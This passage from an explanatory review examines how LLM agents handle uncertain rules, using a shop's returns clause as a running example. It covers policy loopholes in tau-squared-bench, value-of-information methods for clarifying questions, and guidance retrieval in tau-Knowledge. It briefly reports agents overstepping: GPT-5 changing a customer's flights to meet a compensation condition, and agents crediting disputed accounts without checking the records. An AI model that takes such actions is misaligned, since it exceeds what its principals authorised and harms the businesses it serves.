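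The method examines only cases in which the model's answers differ, so, like other consistency checks, it misses a contested clause that the model always reads the same way. Each diagnosis is also slow because it requires ten answers and up to two further model calls.

### Varying one thing at a time

Taparia and colleagues, who objected to the single confidence score, compute three scores instead. Each holds everything fixed except one possible source of variation, then measures the entropy of the resulting answers:

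- *Input ambiguity.* GPT-5 nano writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model answers each once, always taking the most probable next word.
- *Knowledge gaps.* Five slightly different versions of the model answer the original question. The team makes them by training small add-ons, called LoRA adapters, from different random starting points.
- *Decoding randomness.* One model answers the same question five times, drawing its words partly at random.

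On trivia questions, the first and third scores helped predict mistakes. The model was wrong 17% of the time when both were low and 83% when both were high. The knowledge score was no better than chance, at 0.50 for both models tested. One likely reason is that the five versions shared nearly all their training, so they would mostly lack the same facts and could agree on the same wrong answer. Likewise, none of them would know about a staff note the shop had never shown them.

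These experiments tested whether the scores predict errors, not whether they identify the source. A high input score shows that the answer changes with the wording. But the paraphrases are supposed to preserve meaning, so any ambiguity in the question should remain in all five, and a model that always resolves it the same way will score zero. The team also warns that the scores do not add up to a total.

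They chose three sources because they reject the traditional division of uncertainty into two kinds. **Aleatoric** uncertainty is the part that learning cannot remove, such as uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss. **Epistemic** uncertainty comes from what the model has yet to learn. Hou and colleagues use this division and count ambiguity in the input as aleatoric.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty breaks down once a system can talk to people and search. Asking what the user meant can reduce uncertainty about an unclear question that had seemed irreducible, while a search can fail to find missing knowledge that had seemed obtainable. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict in simple cases. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two, one in which the answer is certainly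 yes and another in which it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many are left.

The objection applies directly to rules. Uncertainty about a contested clause is irreducible for an agent that can only ask customers and search files, but reducible for one that can also write to the shop. A label such as "aleatoric" therefore helps with routing only if the designer also specifies what the agent can do and whom it can reach.

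### Splitting the entropy of a decision under a rule

The split that Hou and colleagues use can be extended to the sources that matter for rules. The extension below is an original derivation, with no experiment behind it. Let D be the decision, F the facts that the agent lacks and G the guidance that it has not read. Then

H(D) = I(D; F) + I(D; G | F) + H(D | F, G).

The first term is the uncertainty that learning the facts would remove on average. The second is what learning the guidance would then remove, and the third is what would remain. The equation follows from applying the two-part split twice, first to F and then, with F known, to G.

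Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the customer switched the coffee machine on, or whether an unread staff note treats switching on as use. The two are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The agent refuses the return only if both are true, which has a probability of one in four, so H(D) is 0.81 bits. If she didn't switch it on, the agent accepts the return and no uncertainty remains. If she did, the decision depends on the note, and 1 bit remains. The average is 0.50 bits, so learning the facts removes 0.31 bits on average. Reading the note then removes the other 0.50.

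If the guidance comes first in the formula, the shares change places:

| Order | Facts | Guidance | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Guidance first | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.81 |

The shares depend on the order because the note matters only if she ran the machine, and whether she ran it matters only if the note is strict. On average, learning one makes the other more decisive. A dashboard figure of "62% missing guidance" would therefore reflect the designer's choice of order as well as the state of the case. The terms are also averages over possible answers, so a particular answer can increase uncertainty. If the customer says that she did switch the machine on, the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

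Contested meaning belongs in the last term, but so does model error. Suppose the agent knows about the run with water, has read all the guidance and still refuses in half its attempts. It may be alternating between two defensible readings of "unused", or miscounting the days in half of its attempts. Both leave 1 bit. A further split can separate them in principle:

H(D | F, G) = I(D; R | F, G) + H(D | F, G, R),

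where R is the reading that the agent applies. The designer tells the agent to treat any run as use, collects its decisions, then tells it to count only making coffee. If the decisions become consistent under each instruction, the uncertainty came from the choice of reading. If the agent still wavers, it is making mistakes.

This test needs a list of the defensible readings and a weight for each, and the formula supplies neither. A high last term is a reason to look at the clause, but the clause may still have more than one defensible reading when the term is low, because the agent may apply the same reading every time.

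The agent would also have to estimate the terms from facts and notes it had made up, and Hou's results show how much depends on the quality of such guesses. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work on image classification in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty ranked images in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, although they were supposed to measure different things. Estimates of the terms above could also be strongly correlated.

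### Looking for the second reading in the rule

Contested meaning depends on the rule and the available guidance, so someone can look for it before any customer arrives. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for it in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the version of the customer-service benchmark between τ-bench and τ³-bench. Each test task has one official answer. Cao calls a passage a **policy loophole** if a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text alone.

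The audit has two stages. In the first, an auditor puts four tests to each clause, without looking at how any agent behaved:

- *Scope:* does the clause cover this situation?
- *Boundary:* does it deal with edge cases?
- *Composition:* is its combined effect with other clauses clear?
- *Assumption:* does it depend on something that the policy never states?

The second stage examines tasks that agents failed. A loophole affects a task if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or doesn't address the point, and a competent person could defend the same decision. If no reading of the policy supports the official answer, the task contains a labelling error instead.

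The audit found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail one. Cao sorts them into five categories. The last column shows the number of entries in the catalogue.

| Category | Problem | Example | Loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy omits the situation altogether | May a customer cancel and rebook a flight that she may not modify? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but leaves out a boundary | Can a customer who keeps her delayed flight receive compensation? | 6 |
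| Implicit precondition | A rule uses a concept that the policy does not define | When do "the last 24 hours" begin? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Two rules are clear separately, but perhaps not in sequence | Does upgrading a ticket make its flights changeable? | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules contradict each other | None confirmed | 0 |

The last category is empty because its only candidate was a labelling error. The problems in these policies came from omissions. A program that searched only for contradictions would have found none of the 17.

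#### How the loopholes affected agents

Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. Five of the loopholes affected seven of the tasks. Agents succeeded in 37% of their runs on those seven, compared with 51% on the rest. Repeated runs by the same model also varied more on the affected tasks, with an average variance of 0.110 against 0.068.

Two of the seven tasks depend on a clause about delayed flights that lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that a customer who keeps her booking gets nothing. The official answers gave her a certificate anyway, and only one of 24 runs on these two tasks succeeded. In one run, GPT-5 changed the flights to meet the condition and then issued a certificate for the expected $150. The run scored zero because the official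 answer did not change the flights.

Two other tasks raised the question of whether a customer with a basic economy ticket can upgrade and then change flights. The policy bans changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger change cabin "without changing the flights". That phrase may impose a condition, or it may only mean that a new cabin does not require new flights. In the first of these tasks, GPT-5 and Mistral treated the upgrade as allowing a flight change, while Kimi treated the restriction as still in force.

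GPT-5 scored 65% on the unaffected tasks, the highest of the three models, but only 32% on the seven affected ones. The other two models dropped by only about five points. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have dropped least. This is some evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, but GPT-5's figure comes from only 28 runs.

The 14-point gap between 37% and 51% is also an unreliable measure of how much ambiguity hurts performance. The second stage examined tasks that agents had failed, so a task with an ambiguous clause that every run passed would count as unaffected, which widens the gap. Seven of the 53 failed runs on the affected tasks ended in tool errors or missing data, which had nothing to do with the policy. The case studies are stronger evidence because they show models using the same sentence to justify opposite decisions.

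#### Why the retail tasks were unaffected

The same audit of 114 retail tasks found two loopholes, neither of which affected a task. Under one clause, an agent can call the tools for changing an order only "once per order", but the clause does not specify whether a failed attempt counts. The software allows only one attempt, so an agent cannot act on the reading that failed attempts don't count. The retail tools contain 32 such checks, and the airline tools contain 18. According to the airline's policy, the system does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation.

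Cao concludes that loopholes affect agents when a policy is too complex for its tools to enforce. But the airline policy is both more complex and less strictly enforced than the retail policy, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters more. Retail policies aren't always safe either. Borkakoty and colleagues found ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy. When software blocks one reading of a clause, the clause itself is still ambiguous. Whoever wrote the check has chosen a reading, perhaps without noticing, and customers who would have benefited from the other one never learn that it existed.

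#### Fixing the cases and leaving the clause

While Cao was working on the audit, the company Sierra released τ³-bench, which revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had flagged. A random selection of 29 tasks would include all seven only 1.6% of the time. Sierra also reversed the official answers on compensation, so a customer who keeps her booking no longer gets a certificate. Two groups responsible for the benchmark had read the same clause in opposite ways, which is better evidence of contested meaning than any score.

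Sierra rewrote the simulated customers' instructions and the official answers but left the wording of both policies unchanged. In one of the two upgrade tasks, the customer now asks to upgrade first and then change flights, and the official answer allows it. In the other, she refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, and the official answer is to turn down the change. Cao describes these as opposite answers under the same clause.

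That description goes a little too far. A single rule, that customers may use the two-step route if they want it, would produce both outcomes. Cao proposes a similar amendment, under which agents should not suggest an upgrade for this purpose unless the customer explicitly asks. The earlier version was harder to defend because it rewarded the route in one task and penalised it in the other, and gave agents no basis for telling the two tasks apart. In both versions, the policy doesn't cover a new customer who is open to upgrading. Adding one sentence to it would settle her case and later ones like it, whereas Sierra's revisions settle only the tasks it rewrote.

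#### Auditing a returns clause

The evidence covers two policies and seven affected tasks from one benchmark. Cao used AI tools to suggest possible ambiguities but made the final classifications without them, and acknowledges that deciding which readings a competent person could defend takes judgement. Disagreement across a panel of interpreters would be firmer evidence of ambiguity. In τ²-bench, the policy is also the only guidance, whereas a shop would have to check each suspected loophole against its staff notes and earlier rulings.

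The four tests are easy to apply to "in unused condition". For the scope test, the auditor would check whether the clause covers machines that arrive faulty, since a customer can hardly discover the fault without switching the machine on. For the boundary test, they would check whether a single run with water counts as use. For the composition test, they would compare the clause with any promise that customers may try a product at home. The word "unused" fails the assumption test because the shop never defined it.

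An agent could check each return against the resulting list, which would catch a contested clause even if the agent had always read it the same way. Some questions on the list will rarely arise, just as 12 of Cao's 17 loopholes affected none of the benchmark's tasks. The list will also have gaps. If Hart was right that drafters cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, auditors can't either, and some customer will eventually do something with a coffee machine that the list doesn't cover.

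## Asking the user for missing facts

An agent that lacks a fact only the customer knows has to decide whether to ask for it. A **clarifying question**, which the agent asks before it answers or acts, takes up the customer's time and delays the decision. Without it, the agent may wrongly grant or refuse a refund. Decision theorists weigh that risk against the time and delay by calculating the **value of information**, the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer first. The idea dates from the 1960s, and several research teams applied it to clarifying questions in 2026.

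### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for LLM agents. The agent's belief b gives a probability b(θ) to each possible state θ of the case, and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a if θ is true. If the agent acts now, the best expected utility it can get is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

An answer y to question q would change the belief to b_y, and the agent could then expect V(b_y). It doesn't know which answer it will hear, so it averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities p(y). It then subtracts what it could have expected without asking, and the cost c of the question:

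net value of q = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a staff note counts a coffee machine as used once the customer has opened the box, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that this one is unopened. A wrong decision costs £40 either way, and a correct one costs nothing. Accepting the return now has an expected loss of 40% of £40, or £16, and refusing it has an expected loss of £24. Accepting is the better option, so V(b) is −16. If the customer answers truthfully, the agent will decide correctly and lose nothing, so her answer is worth £16. If asking costs £1, the net gain is £15.

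Now suppose she is returning a packet of filters under the same rule. The agent is as uncertain as before, but a wrong decision costs only £2. Acting now has an expected loss of 80p, so a £1 question would cost more than it could save.

Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question never has a negative expected value, because the agent can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this, assuming that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. The value is zero if the same action stays best whatever the user replies.

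### Asking until the uncertainty falls

Many systems ask the user for clarification whenever uncertainty is above a fixed threshold. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) used such a threshold to create training examples. Five LLMs answered each query, and a program grouped the answers by meaning and computed their entropy. An entropy of 0.45 or more counted as a sign that the query needed clarifying. With five answers, the entropy is zero if all agree and at least 0.5 if even one differs, so any disagreement met the threshold. Another model separately judged whether the query was complete, and a further model settled conflicts between that judgment and the entropy result.

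To choose a question, the system wrote several candidates, simulated a reply to each and had the five models answer again. It kept the candidate with the highest **information gain**, which is the reduction in entropy. The team then trained a single model on about 10,000 of these examples to decide and write its question in one step.

Information gain was a good way to choose between questions. Leaving it out of the training data lowered the share of questions that asked about the right missing detail from 55% to 43% on one test set and from 72% to 51% on another. The finished model was less reliable at deciding whether to ask at all. It decided correctly 82% and 87% of the time on two test sets, but only 65% on a third, which covers general questions.

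This procedure doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be or how much the user minds being asked. The table shows what would happen if an agent applied the 0.45 threshold to its own probabilities. The entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual for this kind of threshold.

| Item returned | Chance it is unopened | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from acting now | Entropy | Threshold rule | Value of information, £1 question |
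|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | 60% | £40 | £16 | 0.67 | Ask | Ask |
| Packet of filters | 60% | £2 | £0.80 | 0.67 | Ask | Act |
| Café espresso machine | 95% | £400 | £20 | 0.20 | Act | Ask |

Lowering the threshold to catch the espresso machine would produce even more questions about filters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of a question equals its information gain if questions are free and the only reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the truth. An agent that maximises information gain therefore acts as if certainty were the only purpose of the conversation.

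### When a language model supplies the estimates

A shop's agent has no table of probabilities for its customers, so Dong and colleagues propose having an LLM estimate them. The LLM gives a probability for each possible state, proposes a few yes-no or multiple-choice questions, predicts how a user in each state would reply, and revises the probabilities for each reply.

The team tested this on a guessing game in which the agent had to identify either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its questions about animals from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, but its questions about diseases only from 7.6 to 7.0. This larger cut where the stakes were lower matches the formula. GPT-4.1's behavior barely changed, with between 11 and 12 questions about animals and 8 about diseases at both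 penalties.

Two games show how a confidence threshold can lead an agent to ask too many questions or too few. With a threshold of 90%, the agent had correctly identified an animal as an alpaca by its eighth question but kept asking until its 17th. On the medical case, it stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions about the animal, but asked 13 about the patient and got the diagnosis right.

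By the team's count, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across all the tasks. The comparison favored the alternatives, because the team tried several settings of each and reported the best. The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the guessing game, calculated as reward minus a penalty for asking questions.

| Cost per question | Best rival | Rival's score | Value of information |
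|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

In the last row, the agent did worse than one that never asked. An agent with accurate estimates would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the cost, so on average it could not do worse. This agent must therefore have overestimated what its questions would achieve. The lead of 1.36 at a cost of 0.05 is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 4.05 for this method and 3.79 for the best rival with the same model, game and cost, a lead of 0.26.

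The models' probabilities matched their actual accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where the stakes are higher. A shop could make better estimates for common cases by counting how many machines of each type come back opened.

### How people decide whether to ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make the same trade-off. In its model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with **expected regret**, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. For the coffee machine, expected regret is £16.

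In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies for characters such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. The bar had four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one in particular. With eight drinks, participants asked for clarification more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they listed every drink more often instead.

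In the second experiment, 118 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask or act when given instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Some uncertainty, such as a second cabinet, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points. A third cabinet or similar added uncertainty did not raise it further, although the chance of opening the wrong cabinet at random rises from a half to two-thirds. The seriousness of a mistake mattered less than the formula would suggest. Ratings for asking were only about 4.5 points higher when an error was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The effect may have been weaker because participants had nothing of their own to lose, but an agent trained to copy such habits would probably give too little weight to the stakes.

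A customer service agent can do the equivalent of listing every drink. If a customer only wants to know the rule, the agent can tell her that the shop takes back unopened machines but not opened ones, and she can apply the rule herself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used the same tactic. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. When the model was allowed some reasoning, these long answers scored better than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. The tactic fails when the agent has to decide on a refund, because it cannot both grant and refuse one.

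### When the user can correct a mistake

An agent may also be able to act first and let the user object. Most earlier research on clarification assumed that the conversation ended with the agent's answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that compares asking first with answering first. It keeps up to five weighted guesses about what the user wants and simulates the user's replies to possible questions. If the user can respond to a wrong answer, it also simulates their corrections. It asks only if asking has the higher expected value after subtracting the effort involved, measured by the number of words each side has to read or write.

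REVOIR was tested on ambiguous general-knowledge questions with a simulated user. The table shows results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. "Information gain" is a version of REVOIR designed to increase certainty instead of improving answers, and ReAct is a common technique in which the model reasons in writing before each step. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Correctness | Questions plus corrections, when allowed | Correctness |
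|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Its answers were only slightly better than those of the threshold method, and ReAct was about as correct. But when the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every word budget, going from 5.6 to 2.6 at the largest. The information-gain version changed little, going from 9.1 to 8.5 at its largest budget, while ReAct and the threshold method asked more. REVOIR's total of questions and corrections also fell, except at the smallest budget. A correction gives the agent much the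 same information as an answer, and if the agent's first guess is right, the user doesn't have to supply that information.

The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooked for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given some example users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and it asked five times as many questions, approximately. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

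More reasoning did not make up for the lack of an explicit calculation. With ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra effort to compose an answer without checking whether any information was missing.

#### Who would make the correction

Relying on corrections is riskier for a returns desk than for a quiz. The agent could refuse every doubtful coffee machine and wait for customers with unopened ones to object. If each objection costs £1.50 to put right, the expected cost is 60% of that, or 90p, which is less than the £1 question. But if one in ten of the wrongly refused customers gives up without objecting, at the full loss of £40, the expected cost rises to £3.21 and asking is cheaper again. If the agent instead wrongly accepts a return, it can expect no correction, because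 the customer has little reason to report a refund she was not entitled to.

People also let errors pass. Human readers checked 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected and would have been satisfied with ten of them. Several of those answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than the simulated user did in REVOIR's tests.

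### Learning which questions to ask

A calculation can only choose between the questions that the model generates. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate better ones in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and had an LLM rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user had the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward responses more likely. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the model's final description.

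When allowed one question per hidden detail, the original model, Qwen3-8B, recovered 28% of the details and the trained version recovered 78%. Without questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

The improvement carried over to people. In a study with 76 participants, each person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant's images moved closer to the photograph than the original model's, gaining 0.016 compared with 0.009 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Participants answered fewer questions per round, 2.8 compared with 4.9, but the questions and answers were longer, so the average conversation grew from about 195 words to 267. The average round still took less time, 440 seconds compared with 534. Because the number of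 questions fell by 43% but the time by only 18%, a designer who sets c as a fixed amount per question, as Dong and colleagues did, would overestimate the time saved.

The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they usually asked too few and recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points less. Their training fixed the number of questions, so it gave them no practice at stopping. Training with simulated users who lost patience did not help, even when the test users were also impatient.

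Almost any detail may improve a requested image, while a returns clause depends on only a few facts, but the same training method should work for rules too. A developer could take complete return cases, hide the facts the clause depends on, and reward the model for correct decisions.

#### Two facts in one message

Longer questions can also make up for a limitation of the value calculation, which looks only one question ahead in both Dong's method and REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this is short-sighted. Suppose the shop accepts opened machines only if the customer never switched them on and still has every part. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, and a wrong decision costs £40. Refusing now is wrong only if both conditions are met, so the expected loss is a quarter of £40, or £10.

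Asking about both conditions at once removes the entire £10 expected loss and makes the message only slightly longer. Asking about either condition alone seems to be worth nothing, because the expected loss still averages £10. A "no" settles the case, but a "yes" leaves an even chance on the other condition and an expected loss of £20.

### The form of a good factual question

When an AI system is applying a rule, a factual question is worth asking the user if it concerns an event or state that the user could observe, the answer could change the outcome, and no record contains the answer.

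| Question | Could she observe it? | Could it change the outcome? | Is it missing from the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you opened the box? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When did the machine arrive? | Yes | Yes | No, the order record has the date |
| Did you buy it as a present? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it in unused condition? | No, she would have to interpret the clause | Yes | Yes |

The condition about outcomes follows from the formula, because an answer that leaves the decision unchanged has no value. People seem to follow this condition without being told. Tsvilodub and colleagues also offered their participants an irrelevant question, "Why should I do that?" Uncertainty raised the rating for the relevant question by about 23 points more than it raised the rating for the irrelevant one.

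The agent should treat the conversation as a record. A customer who writes that her new machine is far too loud has already revealed that she switched it on. The agent should check company systems next, because in the conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, most of the missing information was on the company's side.

An AI agent can examine its own assumptions to find out which facts could change the outcome. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) applied this in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* to an assistant that decides whether to share personal data. In one case, an insurance agent asks the assistant to send a client's insurance details to a coworker on Slack. The request fits two situations: the coworker could be looking after the client while the insurance agent is on leave, which would make sharing appropriate, or could be a friend who wants to gossip, which would not.

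Without this context, the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, varied by 20% between wordings of the prompt. The models also failed to recognise many cases in which sharing was appropriate. Human annotators disagreed about these cases, and the models gave inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly, which suggests that the missing context was the problem.

The team's framework, Camber, adds possible missing context to a case and measures whether the judgements improve. The most effective strategy they tried used the models' own explanations to decide what context to add. One model approved the Slack message "assuming standard company security protocols are in place", so it would be worth checking whether they are. Camber supplied the context without asking anyone, so its results show which facts help but not whether users would provide them.

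The same procedure works for a returns agent. If it explains that it would accept the coffee machine "assuming the box is still sealed", it may need to ask whether the box is sealed. It should check whether the opposite assumption would change its decision, and ask only if it would. In the privacy case, asking whether the client agreed to the sharing would be a good question unless a consent form in the client's file already answers it. Asking whether it is appropriate to share the details would leave the whole judgement to the user.

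### False and mistaken answers

All these tests assume that the user is trying to help, but a customer who wants her money back has a different incentive. In the theory behind REVOIR, the user and the agent share a reward. Tsvilodub's participants read that they and the person giving the instruction had the same goals, and M R's participants could earn a bonus for good performance.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested unhelpful answers in an experiment where the simulated user met 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR remained the best method or came close to it, and its performance held up as the proportion rose to 90%, while ReAct's got worse. An unhelpful reply wastes the question but doesn't change the agent's belief. If one customer in five replies this way, the question about the box is still worth 80% of £16, or £12.80. A false answer does more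 harm because it moves the belief in the wrong direction.

Suppose that everyone with an unopened coffee machine answers truthfully, but half of those with an opened one claim that it is unopened. Of 100 customers, 60 have unopened machines and 40 have opened ones, so 80 will say "unopened" and 20 of them will be wrong. The agent accepts those 80 returns and loses £40 on each of the 20 opened machines, an average of £8 per customer. Without the question, it would have lost an average of £16. The answer is therefore worth £8, half of what it would be worth if everyone were truthful, but still far more than the £1 it costs to ask. In general, the answer is worth £16 multiplied by the share of customers with opened machines who admit it, so the question is worth asking as long as more than one in 16 of them do.

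By the same reasoning, the agent should verify an answer when the remaining chance that it is false, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of checking. A customer who says "unopened" still has a 25% chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of £10, so a £5 staff inspection that settled the matter would be worth it. If only one in 20 customers with opened machines gave a false answer, that chance would fall to about 3% and the expected loss to about £1.30, and the shop should accept the answer without an inspection. A shop can estimate the chance by inspecting a random sample of the machines that customers described as unopened.

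How much evidence the agent needs beforehand also depends on when the facts can be checked. If it approves the return but holds the refund until the machine arrives, staff can look at the box when they unpack it, and the agent can still reverse its decision. A refund paid on her word alone is harder to recover, so the agent needs more evidence before paying it.

A customer can give a false answer without lying. She may forget when a parcel came, or not know that someone else in the house has opened it. Vague questions also cause errors. If the agent asks whether a machine is "unused", a customer who has run it once with water may honestly say yes, and the agent would then record her interpretation of the clause as a fact. "Have you opened the box?" leaves less room for interpretation. The agent should also ask before it explains which answer would qualify for a refund, and treat an answer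 that conflicts with the customer's earlier messages as a reason to check.

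## Retrieving guidance when the system does not know the rule

A customer can tell the agent what she did with her coffee machine, but not how the shop treats a test run with plain water. If the shop has a written rule on this, the agent has to find it. The passage it finds must be current, cover this sale and settle this case, as well as being on the right topic.

### From the case to a passage that decides it

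The agent should run one search with the rule's key terms and another with the facts in everyday words, such as "switched on" and "ran water through it". A search for "unused condition" will find the clause that the agent has already read, but it may miss a staff note headed "Testing appliances" that does not repeat the clause's wording. Keyword search requires both queries because it ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Embedding search compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can match "ran water through it" with "test run", but it may also return an irrelevant note about kettles.

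Definitions, exceptions and earlier rulings need separate searches because they are often in different documents from the rule. The shop might define "used" in its terms of sale, make an exception for faulty goods in its warranty policy and keep past rulings in a log. The system should also search again when it learns new facts. If the customer adds that the machine leaked, the exception for faulty goods may decide the case.

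The agent then has to check whether it may rely on what it found. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough to make a legal claim reliable. The source must also have the right status and support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. A shop's agent can make simpler versions of these checks.

| Check | Question | How a note could fail it |
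|---|---|---|
| Version | Was it in force on the date that matters? | The shop withdrew the note last year |
| Scope | Does it cover this product, sales channel and country? | The note is about purchases in the shop, and she bought online |
| Authority | Did someone with power over the clause issue it? | The "note" is a colleague's opinion in a staff chat |

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a fictional bank, and one task requires them to check which promotions are current. A customer wants a single recommendation for each of two kinds of account. Several accounts meet all her requirements, so the agent must use the bank's current promotions to choose between them. The bank's files contain two promotion notices for each kind of account. The simulated date is 14 November 2025, and the October promotions, which favour different accounts from the November ones,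 ended on 12 November. An agent that finds an October notice and stops there will probably recommend the wrong account.

Finally, the agent tests whether the passage decides this case. It can restate the passage as a condition and an outcome, enter the known facts, and see whether the outcome follows without any further assumption. There are three possible results:

| Result | What the agent found | Next step |
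|---|---|---|
| The guidance decides the case | "Switching an appliance on counts as use" | Apply it |
| The guidance conflicts | One current note treats switching on as use, and another allows a rinse with water | Apply the shop's rule for such conflicts, if it has one; otherwise escalate |
| The guidance is silent | A note on kettles and nothing on coffee machines | Check that the search was adequate, then escalate |

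If the outcome depends on a fact that the agent lacks, the guidance covers the case, and the agent should go back to the customer or the records for that fact. The kettle note is harder to apply because one person could argue that it extends to coffee machines, which also heat water, and another could defend the opposite reading. The agent should send the note along with its question instead of assuming that it applies.

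### Finding the rule and applying it

*τ-Knowledge*, released in March 2026, is the most detailed test of this work so far. The agent serves a bank's simulated customers and starts without the bank's detailed policies, which are spread over 698 documents. Some of these documents contain the names of 51 tools, so an agent that never finds the document on replacing a card cannot replace one. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. An agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

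| How the agent got the guidance | Best success rate on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| No documents | About 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | About 12% |
| Keyword search | 24.5% |
| Embedding search | 24.7% |
| Searching the files with typed commands | 25.5% |
| Only the needed documents, supplied in advance | 39.7% |

GPT-5.2 scored highest with every search method, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest with the documents supplied. The best searching agent had only a 13.4% chance of completing a task in all four attempts.

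The choice of search method made little difference. On average, the models succeeded in about 17% of tasks with either keyword or embedding search, and in 19% with typed commands. The models' queries mattered more. With the same embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off retrieved 28%.

The 39.7% comes from a condition in which the agent was given the documents it needed and did not have to search for them. Two reviewers had confirmed that these documents were sufficient for each task, so the remaining failures came mainly from using them badly. Supplying the documents raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 15 points over its best result with search, but it still failed in 60% of attempts. In one task, a customer asks first for a dispute and then for a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher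 limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order she gave them. In another, a customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes, and many agents credited her account without checking, although the system had just shown that one was still under review.

One wrong step fails the whole task, so the models didn't necessarily misapply 60% of the rules they read. If a task needs 9.5 correct tool calls and errors are independent, an agent that gets 91% of its calls right will complete about 40% of tasks. A coffee-machine return takes fewer steps, so an agent with the same accuracy per call should complete it more often.

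#### Searching on a guess

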